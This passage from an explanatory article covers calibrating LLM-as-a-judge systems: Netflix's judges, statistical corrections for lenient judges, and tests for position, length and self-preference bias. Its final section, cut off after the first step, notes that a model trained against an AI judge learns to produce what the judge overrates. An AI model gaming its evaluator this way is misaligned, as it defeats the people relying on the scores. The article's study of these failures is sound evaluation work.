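When Netflix had a model grade every criterion at once, the model did poorly. The company now uses a separate judge for each criterion. All the judges run on the same language model, but each has its own instructions, with the relevant facts about the show and a summary of the guidelines. Each judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. Netflix used a program and about 300 examples to improve the wording of the instructions, then refined the best versions by hand. The early judge for precision did well, but the one for clarity did badly.

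The judge's verdicts on tone were noticeably more accurate with medium-length explanations than with short ones, and slightly more accurate still with long ones. But Netflix's creative staff read the explanations as evidence for each verdict, and long ones are tiring to read. So Netflix lets the judge reason at any length, then has it write a short summary before the verdict. With this format, accuracy on tone rose from 86.55% to 87.85%.

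If Netflix used the whole reference set, that is a net gain of about eight synopses out of 600. If the new format corrected 20 verdicts and made 12 others wrong, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five. If it corrected eight and made none wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation. Either way, the new format gave Netflix explanations that people can read, with no loss of accuracy.

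For tone and clarity, Netflix also runs the judge five times on each synopsis and takes the majority verdict, which clearly improved accuracy. If the judge gets a difficult synopsis right 60% of the time, the majority of five runs will be right 68% of the time. But if the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right just 32% of the time. Voting reduces random variation, so it helps if the judge is right more than half the time on most difficult synopses, but it can't correct a misunderstanding of the rubric.

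Voting across five runs made no difference for the precision judge, which writes short explanations and tended to give the same verdict each time. A company can run its own judge five times on a few dozen examples to see how often the verdict changes before paying for five runs on every example.

Netflix also tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At the highest effort setting, one did better on tone than the judge with summaries, but Netflix decided that the small gain didn't justify the cost.

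### Checking facts

Factual errors in synopses are commonly about the plot, details such as genre or release date, the cast and crew, or awards. Netflix has a separate checker for each of these four categories and gives each checker only the material it needs. For example, the plot checker might get the script, and the awards checker a list of awards. If any checker finds an error, the synopsis fails.

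This strict rule causes more false alarms. If each of the four checkers wrongly rejects 3% of accurate synopses, and their mistakes are independent, together they will wrongly reject 11.5%.

A synopsis can also mislead without stating anything false, for example by implying a romance that never happens. According to thenote.app's *Netflix TechBlog*, a collection of summaries, Netflix has since redesigned its fact-checking so that one judge examines what a synopsis states and another examines what it implies. Netflix accepts their confident verdicts. In doubtful cases, another model turns the weak points in their reasoning into separate claims, which other judges check. The system now catches 86% of bad synopses, up from 77%. The cost per synopsis fell by 52.4%, mainly because easy cases no longer go through several expensive checks.

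### Synopsis scores and viewing

Netflix measures viewers' response to a synopsis in two ways. The take fraction is how often members who see the synopsis start watching, and the abandonment rate is how often members who start soon stop. Netflix has used A/B tests to confirm that both are useful short-term proxies for whether members keep their subscriptions. It needs both because a misleading synopsis can raise the take fraction and the abandonment rate together.

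To find out whether its judges' scores have anything to do with viewing, Netflix compares synopses of the same show. These invented figures illustrate why:

| Synopsis | Criteria passed | Members who start watching |
|---|---|---|
| Hit drama, first version | 2 of 4 | 8.0% |
| Hit drama, second version | 3 of 4 | 8.4% |
| Documentary, first version | 3 of 4 | 1.0% |
| Documentary, second version | 4 of 4 | 1.1% |

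The synopsis with the best score has far fewer viewers than the one with the worst, because most people prefer the drama. Within each show, however, the better synopsis does better. Meta paired texts from the same ad for a similar reason. Netflix estimates the relationship like this:

difference in viewing = β × difference in the judge's score + other influences

It calculates both differences within a show and scales them by how much that show's synopses usually vary. A positive β for the take fraction means higher-scoring synopses tend to attract more viewers, and a negative β for abandonment means fewer of those viewers tend to abandon the show. Netflix found that precision and clarity were especially good predictors. A higher weighted score, which combines all the criteria, also predicted more starts and less abandonment.

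This is a correlation, and Netflix acknowledges that it had no clean experimental variation in the scores. Because it personalises synopses, its system may show the better ones to people who were more likely to watch anyway. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Chen, 2026), a paper on Netflix's recommendation systems, warns that views and clicks depend on the quality of content but also on how it is presented, the size of its audience and how the recommendation model behaves.

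Random assignment would solve only part of the problem, because a clearer synopsis might also mention a famous actor, whose name might be what attracts viewers. Netflix could have a writer correct only the fault that the judge found, then show each member either the old or the new version at random. If the corrected version attracted more viewers, the fault had been putting viewers off.

A weak correlation also doesn't prove that a criterion is unimportant to viewers, because the judge's errors shrink the measured effect. If half the synopses pass and the judge is wrong 13% of the time, the measured difference in viewing between good and bad synopses would be only 74% of the real difference. Netflix may have reasons to keep a criterion that has no effect on viewing, such as maintaining a consistent voice.

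### Explaining recommendations

Netflix's second project applies AI judges to text that reaches members without a person reading it first. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains a recommendation by linking it to something the member has watched, for example by calling a holiday romance "much like *My Secret Santa*". During tests, it produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. Many members can see the same explanation, including any mistake in it.

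The first reference set contained about 900 explanations. Netflix's writing experts wrote some difficult examples, a language model generated borderline ones, and the rest came from the system's own output. People labelled every explanation and wrote a reason for each fail.

About 54% of the examples were fails, a far higher share than in the system's normal output. This gave Netflix about 486 bad explanations for estimating specificity. A random sample of 900 would have included only about 45 if 5% of ordinary explanations were bad.

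A set like this can't show how many bad explanations reach members. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good explanations and rejects 90% of bad ones, and 50 of every 1,000 are bad. It will pass 855 good explanations and five bad ones, so 0.6% of those it passes are bad. It will also reject 95 good ones and 45 bad ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes. To measure the real rates, a company has to label a random sample of live output or correct the judge's scores statistically, which the next section covers.

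### Right verdict, wrong reason

Every explanation has to meet three essential criteria, which Netflix keeps confidential. Each criterion has its own judge. To calibrate a judge, Netflix rewrites its rubric and leaves the underlying model alone:

1. The judge labels each training example and gives a reason.
2. A second model looks at the explanations that both the judge and a person rejected, and decides whether they gave the same reason.
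3. A third model receives the judge's wrong verdicts, along with the right verdicts it reached for the wrong reason, and rewrites the rubric.
4. The process repeats, and Netflix keeps the rubric that does best on separate examples.

The judge's reasons matter because Netflix sends them back to the model that writes the explanations. Suppose an explanation calls a grim crime series a "light-hearted mystery". A person rejects it because the series isn't light-hearted, while the judge rejects it because the series isn't a mystery. Their verdicts match, but the writing model would follow the judge's reason, removing "mystery" and keeping "light-hearted".

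Kong and colleagues compared this method with one that used only the wrong verdicts, repeating the experiment with eight random divisions of the data. Results differed by criterion:

- On the first, using reasons raised specificity more, but the judge also rejected more good explanations.
- On the second, the original rubric was already close to the best possible score, and the methods did equally well.
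- On the third, the method without reasons made specificity worse each time it revised the rubric, so it ended up keeping roughly the original. The method with reasons improved it.

The researchers didn't compare their method with other programs that automatically improve instructions, so a company could get similar results from one of those.

Kong and colleagues also tested the model that compares reasons, and it agreed with people 98.6% of the time on 300 pairs. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs matched. If most did, a model that always answered "same reason" would also score well. They also caution that the model belongs to the same family as the judge, so the two may make the same mistakes.

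### Deciding which errors matter most

To choose between rubrics, Netflix combines three measures:

score = 3 × specificity + sensitivity + agreement on reasons

Agreement on reasons is the share of all bad explanations that the judge rejects for the same reason as a person. Here is how two invented rubrics would score:

| | Specificity | Sensitivity | Agreement on reasons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
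| Rubric A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 4.05 |
| Rubric B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.20 |

Netflix would choose rubric B, even though it rejects 25% of good explanations and rubric A rejects only 5%. When the judge wrongly rejects an explanation, Netflix rewrites it or shows nothing, but a bad explanation that passes could damage members' trust. The actual preference for strictness is stronger than three to one, because catching a bad explanation for the right reason counts towards both specificity and agreement on reasons, and so can count four times as much as sensitivity.

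Under these weights, a judge that rejected everything would score at least 3, while a judge with a specificity of 0.60, a sensitivity of 0.80 and agreement on reasons of 0.35 would score 2.95. A company that copies the formula should also set a minimum sensitivity. The weights should also depend on the consequences of each kind of error. If the headphone shop has its staff answer every customer whose AI reply fails, a false rejection takes several minutes of someone's time, and a weight of three may be too high for minor faults.

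### Rewriting until the judge is satisfied

When an explanation fails, the writing model gets the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. If the last version fails too, Netflix shows no explanation. More than 75% of explanations eventually passed, and the whole system cost a few thousand dollars a week to run.

Kong and colleagues chose three attempts after testing four writing models on 1,000 explanations, with up to 12 rewrites each. The three stronger models made at least 80% of their possible gains in the first three or four rewrites. Fewer than half of the weakest model's explanations passed the judge, even with up to 12 rewrites. A company with a poor writing model would probably benefit more from a better model than from extra attempts.

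Extra attempts also give bad text more chances to get through. If the judge misses 10% of bad drafts, and the model keeps writing bad drafts for a difficult title, the chance that at least one of four passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The drafts aren't independent, so the true figure will differ, but the judge's miss rate on single drafts can understate how many errors survive rewriting. This is a reason for people to check rewritten explanations separately, as Netflix does.

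### Watching for drift

A judge that works today may become less accurate as new titles arrive and standards change. Each week during its tests, Netflix samples explanations that passed immediately, explanations that passed after rewriting and explanations it dropped, about 300 in total. It includes extra examples from newer titles, where it expects problems to appear first. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct.

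Netflix then scores the judge and each rater against the majority verdicts. It does this separately for specificity, sensitivity and agreement on reasons. The lowest acceptable score for the judge is:

floor = average rater score − 2 × standard deviation of the rater scores

The standard deviation measures how much the raters' specificities differ. If three raters have specificities of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.80, the average is 0.86 and the standard deviation is √((0.06² + 0² + 0.06²) / 2) = 0.06. The floor is then 0.86 − 2 × 0.06 = 0.74. A judge with a specificity of 0.75 would pass, although it misses 25% of bad explanations and the worst rater misses 20%.

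Netflix uses a moving floor because some weeks are harder than others. When people find the explanations difficult, they disagree more, the floor drops, and the judge doesn't get blamed for cases that people also find hard. But the formula can't tell difficult explanations from a careless rater:

| Rater scores | Average | Standard deviation | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.86, 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
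| 0.98, 0.86, 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 0.87, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

The raters are equally good on average in all three rows. In the second row, the division among the raters would let the judge miss 38% of bad explanations without triggering an alert. In the third row, a judge scoring 0.83 would trigger an alert. If the week's sample included 60 bad explanations, the margin of error on that score would be about nine percentage points, so the alert could easily be a false alarm.

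Three raters are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the observed value is 0.06, the true one could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.38. With ten raters, the range would be about 0.04 to 0.11.

The rule is slightly unfair to the judge in one respect, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. If three raters are each right 90% of the time, each matches the majority 91% of the time, but an equally accurate judge matches it only 88% of the time. Calderon and colleagues avoid this by leaving out one rater at a time.

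A slow decline is harder to catch. With the first set of raters, the judge's score could fall from 0.85 to 0.75 over several months without going below the floor. A company can add a fixed minimum and combine several weeks of results. Combining four weeks with 60 bad explanations each would cut the margin of error from nine points to about four. The company can also run the judge on the same set of examples every week. If those scores change, the judge has changed, perhaps because the supplier updated the model. If they stay the same while scores on new explanations fall, the explanations have become harder for it to judge.

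Netflix's judge stayed above the floor in every week of a five-week test, so the company hasn't yet had to respond to an alert in live use. If it does, staff must approve the new rubric before it takes effect, and Netflix will keep the old one in case it has to switch back.

So far, the weekly check has been more useful for finding faults in the criteria than for finding drift. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of a Netflix post about the project, gives several examples. Some explanations overstated how similar two titles were, although each detail was correct. Some met a criterion with a single vague adjective such as "exciting". Others compared stand-up comedians whose shows had similar labels but very different tones or cultural backgrounds. People and AI judges could agree perfectly on such cases while applying an inadequate rubric.

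When the same fault keeps appearing, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judges follow. A company that does this should also relabel the old examples that the change affects, or it will calibrate the judge to a standard it has abandoned.

### The live test

Kong and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped members. For five weeks, tens of millions of people using Netflix's mobile app saw either explanations that had passed the judges or no explanations. The explanations increased viewing of titles that members hadn't watched before by 0.2%, and sessions in which members found something to play by 0.3%. Both increases are relative and statistically significant. If 40% of sessions normally led to a successful play, a 0.3% increase would add about 1.2 successful sessions per 1,000.

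The researchers reported only the measures they considered most relevant to discovery. If they looked at many others, a few results could have passed the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. No member formally complained about the quality of an explanation, but few would bother to report one odd sentence.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the synopsis correlation, but the test measured the effect of the explanations as a whole, not of the judges. Explanations without any judge might have done just as well, or the judges might have prevented errors that would have driven people away. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because nobody saw unjudged explanations.

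To measure the judges' contribution, Netflix would need a third group that sees every explanation as first written, except offensive ones. The difference between judged and unjudged explanations is probably smaller than the difference between explanations and none, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Netflix could reduce that number by testing only titles whose first explanation failed and whose rewritten version passed, because the two groups would see the same text for all other titles.

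## Correcting a lenient AI judge: feedback on student programs

Netflix makes its judges strict on purpose, but without such an adjustment an AI judge can be very lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), mostly at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 language models as judges of feedback on students' programs. Most of the models approved more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. The researchers then looked for ways to get an accurate pass rate from such judges.

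### Fourteen models grade one another

The study used 366 faulty Python programs that students had submitted for 69 high-school assignments. In one example, the student has to swap the values of two variables but writes `x, y = x, y`, which changes nothing. Each of the 14 models wrote comments to help the student fix the program, then judged every model's comments, including its own, as valid or invalid. An invalid comment might suggest a wrong fix or refer to code that isn't there.

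Experts labelled all the comments from six of the models and found that 86.5% to 95.4% of each model's comments were valid. Only about 7.5% of comments were invalid overall, so even a very lenient judge could have high accuracy.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but passed only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. The newest judges in the study date from 2025, so current models may catch more.

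### Letting four judges overrule ten

A majority vote doesn't help much when most of the judges are lenient, and it caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. Its estimates of the six models' pass rates were all within 2.8 percentage points of the experts' figures, compared with 4.8 points for the majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge.

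Missing verdicts also affected the veto less. The judges often answered in the wrong format, which left 9.7% of verdicts unusable. The majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points until the researchers recovered most of those verdicts.

However, the veto's estimates are accurate partly because its mistakes cancel out. If 75 of 1,000 comments were invalid, the veto would reject about 42 valid comments and pass about 52 invalid ones. Its pass rate of 93.5% would be close to the true share of valid comments, 92.5%, but students would still see most of the invalid comments, and about two-thirds of the rejected comments would be valid. The researchers chose the threshold of four because it worked best on these six models, so it may do worse on others.

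### Correcting a pass rate

A company that knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake can correct for them directly. The judge's pass rate includes the good outputs it passes and the bad ones it misses:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

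Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests.

Suppose the headphone shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25. If 70% of the AI's replies are good, the judge passes 0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 89.7% of all replies. If 90% are good, it passes 93.9%. A 20-point improvement therefore looks like one of about four points. The formula recovers both true rates. In the second case, for example, (0.939 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 0.90.

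Dividing by 0.21 also magnifies any error in the observed rate. If that rate is one point too high, the corrected rate is almost five points too high. An observed rate above 96% gives a corrected rate above 100%, which the shop would have to cut to 100%. If a judge passes 96% of good replies and 96% of bad ones, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible, because the verdicts contain no information about quality.

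### Estimating every judge's errors at once

Jain and colleagues applied the same equation to all 14 judges together. Each judge's verdicts on each model's comments gave one observed pass rate, for a total of 196. The 42 unknowns were the true pass rate for each of the 14 models and the sensitivity and specificity of each of the 14 judges. A program searched for the values that best reproduced the observed rates.

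The pass rates alone weren't enough, because a rate of 94% can come from excellent comments and an accurate judge, or from worse comments and a lenient one. Without human labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points, so the researchers penalised the program when its values differed from those the experts' labels implied. The method did about as well as the minority veto with labels for one model's comments, and its error fell to 1.2 points with labels for five models.

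The 1.2 figure isn't directly comparable with the veto's 2.8. The correction uses five of the six labelled models, leaving only one for testing, so 1.2 is an average of errors on single models, while 2.8 is the largest of six errors. However, the veto's threshold was chosen on the same models it was tested on, which gave the veto an advantage.

The human labels also take a lot of time. The experts spent about 200 hours labeling some 5,000 comments from five models, or about 25 an hour. At that pace, they could label 400 random comments from a new model in 16 hours and estimate its pass rate to within about 2.6 points without any judge. The regression becomes worthwhile when a company has many models to compare, because it can reuse the same labels.

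### Combining the two sources of uncertainty

A corrected rate is uncertain because the judge has graded only a sample of outputs, and because people have checked its accuracy on only a small reference set. Lee and colleagues combine both in one formula:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m_bad + t² × g(1 − g)/m_good] / (g + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, g the sensitivity and b the specificity. The judge graded n outputs, and the reference set has m_good good outputs and m_bad bad ones. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

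Suppose the shop's lenient judge passes 93.9% of 5,000 replies, and staff have labelled another 200 random replies, 180 as good and 20 as bad. The corrected rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about 16 points. Uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity accounts for 62% of the variance, uncertainty about its specificity for 34%, and the sample of 5,000 replies for only 4%. Running the judge on another million replies would therefore barely narrow the margin.

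Sensitivity matters most here because most replies are good. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad outputs first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label. For this judge, the best split of 200 labels would be about 160 good replies and 40 bad ones, but the margin would still be 15 points.

The shop would do better to ignore the judge and use only the 200 staff labels, which estimate the pass rate to within about four points. Lee and colleagues calculated when their correction beats human labels alone, assuming many judge verdicts and equal sensitivity and specificity. Both rates have to be at least about 85% if half the outputs are good, and about 93% if 90% are good.

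### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many judge verdicts without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's average is from people's on the labelled outputs, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the rest:

estimate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − (judge's pass rate − people's pass rate on labelled outputs)

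If the judge passes 94% of the 200 labelled replies and staff pass 90%, the judge's pass rate is four percentage points too high. Subtracting four points from its 93.9% pass rate on the other replies gives a corrected rate of 89.9%.

This method can also add noise if the judge is poor. A tuned version therefore starts from the human labels and uses the judge only as much as its accuracy justifies:

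estimate = people's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs)

If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and if it is 1, the formula is the same as the one above. The value that minimises the variance depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. These are the margins of error for the shop with 5,000 judge verdicts, 200 random human labels and a true pass rate of 90%:

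| Method | Sensitivity 0.96, specificity 0.25 | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Pass-rate correction | 15.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Tuned version | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |

The lenient judge adds almost nothing to the 200 labels. Even with the better judge, they are only about as useful as 286 labels alone.

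Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They used 414 to 494 votes for each of three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as the human labels, estimated Claude's win rate, and repeated this 1,000 times.

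A 90% confidence interval should contain the true win rate 90% of the time. Intervals based on the judges' uncorrected verdicts never contained it in some cases, including both judges' verdicts on Claude against Qwen3-235B. The corrected intervals were reliable but differed greatly in width:

| Method | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Pass-rate correction | 0.76–0.96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
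| Tuned version | 0.27–0.30 |

A win rate can only be between 0 and 1, so the pass-rate correction was nearly useless here. Even the tuned version gained little or nothing from the judges, because the standard formula would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone. These judges were poor. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect. A company should therefore calculate the interval from its human labels alone before crediting the judge with extra precision.

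### When the reference set differs from live data

Prediction-powered inference needs human labels on a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. Suppose the shop adds bad replies to its reference set until they make up half of it, to help measure the judge's specificity. The lenient judge passes 85.5% of this set and staff pass 50%. Subtracting the 35.5-point difference from the judge's 93.9% pass rate on live replies gives an estimate of 58.4%, although 90% of live replies are good.

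The pass-rate correction still gives 90%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many bad replies the set contains. Lee and colleagues prefer it mainly for this reason. Chen and colleagues got better results with prediction-powered inference, but they assumed a random reference set. If the shop knows how likely it was to choose each reply for labelling, it can still use prediction-powered inference by weighting the labels to undo the imbalance.

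The pass-rate correction fails when the judge's error rates change. Suppose a new version of the shop's AI makes mistakes that are harder to notice, and the judge's specificity falls from 0.25 to 0.10. If 80% of the new replies are good, the judge passes 94.8%, and a correction using the old specificity estimates that 94% are good. Jain and colleagues' regression also assumes stable error rates, which they acknowledge may not hold for every kind of error. Under either method, the shop needs new labels on a random sample of the new replies. Lee and colleagues also suggest correcting groups of outputs separately, such as short and long replies, if the judge's errors differ between them.

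### Testing for position bias

The corrections so far apply to an average. A company can also look for particular causes of error, starting with the order in which the judge sees two outputs. To test for this, the company shows the judge every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If the judge picks the output shown first both times, its choice was based on position.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that four judges changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs of news and other summaries when they had to pick a winner. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments of advertising in AI replies, reports an average error of 31.4% across eight judges after a swap.

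Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how far each of 21 judges was from choosing each position half the time. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge with a small gap can still change its verdict often when the replies are swapped. If a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and picks the reply shown first both times in 15 pairs and the reply shown second both times in another 15, it favours neither position overall but contradicts itself in 30 pairs.

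Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal position bias either. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had two of the strongest position biases, yet they gave nearly identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the comparisons. A company should run each comparison in both orders, keep the verdicts that agree, and treat the others as ties or give them to a person. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which had judges compare student essays, verdicts changed with the order mostly when the two essays were close in quality.

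A judge that grades one output at a time can have a related bias, because the order in which its instructions list the scores may influence its grades. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

### Testing for length bias

Reversing the order of two replies can't remove a judge's preference for the longer one, because their lengths stay the same. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark designed so that the answer that looks better is the worse one. The judges agreed with people 48.3% of the time. When the researchers averaged the verdicts from both orders, agreement fell to 45.6%, because position bias had partly hidden the length bias.

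Researchers disagree about how common length bias still is. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges. But the longer answer may sometimes be better, so a company needs to know whether length affects its judge more than it affects people. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, tested this with a regression on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions:

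log-odds that A wins = a × difference in length + b × difference in content + c × difference in citations + other influences

They fitted the equation separately to people's choices and to each judge's. For people, length had no clear effect after accounting for the other differences. Two of the four judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers. All four judges also favoured varied citations more than people did, although the judges couldn't open the sources. Telling the judges not to favour length changed at most 3% of their verdicts, so a company can't assume that such an instruction has worked.

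The shop can do a simpler version of this test by counting how often staff and the judge each prefer the longer reply. It can also add a few empty sentences to some good replies and check whether the judge prefers the padded versions.

### Testing for own-model preference

A judge that often picks answers from its own model may be biased, or that model may write better answers. Checking only the cases where the model's answer was wrong rules out the second explanation. But even an unbiased judge may pick the wrong answer in these cases, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers solves it.

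Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. On one reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3% of being better than a correct one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across their experiments, the judge's uncertainty on such questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent bias. After correcting for it, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

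Some bias remains, though. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared eight judges' rankings of medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Judges favored answers from other models by the same developer about as strongly. Without a rubric, seven of the eight judges still showed the preference, and hiding the models' names made little difference.

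By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that judges no longer favoured their own model's selections when the source was hidden. But they scored selections higher when these were labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another's, even if the labels were false. The studies used different tasks, which may explain why their results differ. Removing names is sensible but not sufficient.

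A company can avoid much of the problem by using a judge whose developer made none of the models being compared. If it can't, it should run the medical study's test with people as the outside judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also stresses adjusting for answer quality before concluding that a judge favours its own developer's models.

### An average can be right when the pairs are wrong

A corrected average is enough to decide which version of an AI to launch, but training uses individual preference pairs. Suppose the shop's judge prefers a new version's reply in 600 of 1,000 pairs, while the shop estimates from human labels that the true number is 550. The judge may have wrongly chosen the new reply in 100 pairs and the old one in 50. Correcting the total doesn't show which 150 labels are wrong. If the shop reversed 50 of the 600 at random, it would fix about eight labels and make about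 42 correct ones wrong.

Mukherjee and Sitaram measured how much such errors matter in training. They corrected individual verdicts with a probe, a small classifier trained on human labels to read the judge's internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. They then used DPO to train a small model on LLMBar pairs labelled by the judge, by the probe or by people, and tested whether it favoured the answers people preferred:

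| Source of labels | Accuracy on LLMBar | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | 46.3% | 90.6% |
| Probe | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| People | 82.5% | 96.0% |

On LLMBar, a model trained on the judge's labels did no better than guessing. The gain was much smaller on RewardBench 2, a more conventional test. The LLMBar result comes from only 80 test pairs, and always choosing the shorter answer would be 79.9% accurate there. When the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probe's agreement with people fell from 84.6% to 68.6%. The probe also requires access to the judge's activations, which companies usually don't have for commercial models.

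### Choosing which pairs people should review

A company that can't correct verdicts this way has to have people check some of them. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, developed a method that chooses which pairs to check and uses the answers to correct others:

1. A reward model converts each pair into numbers that describe the difference between the two answers.
2. A small model, trained on the pairs people have checked, estimates the chance that the judge's choice is right.
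3. The method adjusts uncertain estimates using similar pairs whose labels it trusts.
4. People check the most useful uncertain pairs, and the process repeats.

On 2,949 pairs of coding answers, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 63.9% of the time. After people checked about 101 pairs, AURA raised this to 67.2%. Four simpler methods that learned from 590 human labels all made the verdicts worse.

The gain amounts to about 97 pairs. Checking 101 random pairs and correcting the wrong ones would fix about 36. About a third of the labels are still wrong afterwards, too many for a company to train on confidently. The choice of pairs also mattered less than the method's name suggests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, checking the selected pairs raised agreement by 3.33 points, compared with 2.80 for random pairs. Without the third step, the method reversed more than 2,000 labels and agreement fell by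 ten points.

The shop can start more simply by sending staff the pairs where the judge's choice changes when the two answers are swapped, or where several judges disagree. Jain and colleagues also suggest concentrating labels on outputs the judges disagree on. But in their study, the 14 judges unanimously passed about a quarter of the invalid comments, and staff who saw only disagreements would miss such errors. The shop should therefore reserve some of the reviews for a random sample, which it also needs to estimate the overall error rate.

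### Making scores comparable

Some judges give scores instead of choosing winners, and they may give a 4 where a person would give a 3. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 ways of converting a judge's scores to the human scale at Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Their preferred method matches scores by their position in each distribution. If a 4 is in the middle of the judge's scores and a 3 is in the middle of people's, the method turns the judge's 4s into 3s.

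This reduced the typical error on a five-point scale from about 0.77 points to 0.53. Stopping after 100 or 200 labelled examples worked better than using rules meant to detect when the conversion had stopped improving. The kind of task mattered more than the method. Conversion worked well when every output had the same rubric, but no method did well on a benchmark with a different rubric for each item. The shop should therefore fit separate conversions for refund replies and product descriptions.

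Converting the scores didn't improve the judge's ranking of outputs, which had a correlation of 0.494 with people's ranking both before and after. If a judge scores a bad reply above a good one, changing all its 4s to 3s may tie them, but it won't put the good reply first.

Scores from comparisons, like reward scores, can't be compared across requests, so the highest-scoring reply to a customer may still be too poor to send.

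Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, solved this for search results at the AI company Cohere. A judge first compares the documents found for each query, then answers the same five yes/no questions about every document, such as whether it directly answers the query. The researchers combine the two using item response theory, a method for scoring exams:

chance of a yes = 1 / (1 + e^−(sharpness × (stretch × score + shift − difficulty)))

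Each question has a difficulty and a sharpness, both of which are the same for every query. Sharpness is how clearly the question separates good documents from bad ones. Each query has its own stretch and shift. If the documents for one query pass many more questions than those for another, the first query gets a higher shift, which raises its scores. The stretch corrects for queries on which the judge's comparisons were unusually decisive or hesitant.

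Schmidt and colleagues checked the results against 7,080 grades from 46 people. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The order of documents within each query stayed the same, so this method can't repair a preference pair either, but it can show which pairs have a winner that still isn't good enough. The shop could use it to find requests where even the best reply fails, and have staff write a better one before training on the pair.

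## Training a model against AI judges: a controlled experiment

Training a model against an AI judge changes the judge's error rates, because the model learns to write whatever the judge overrates. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this can go by training models against small AI judges and checking the results with a much stronger judge.

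### How the experiment worked

Having people grade every version of every model would have cost too much, so OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took their place as the "gold standard", whose scores counted as correct. The experiment had four steps:

1. The gold standard scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
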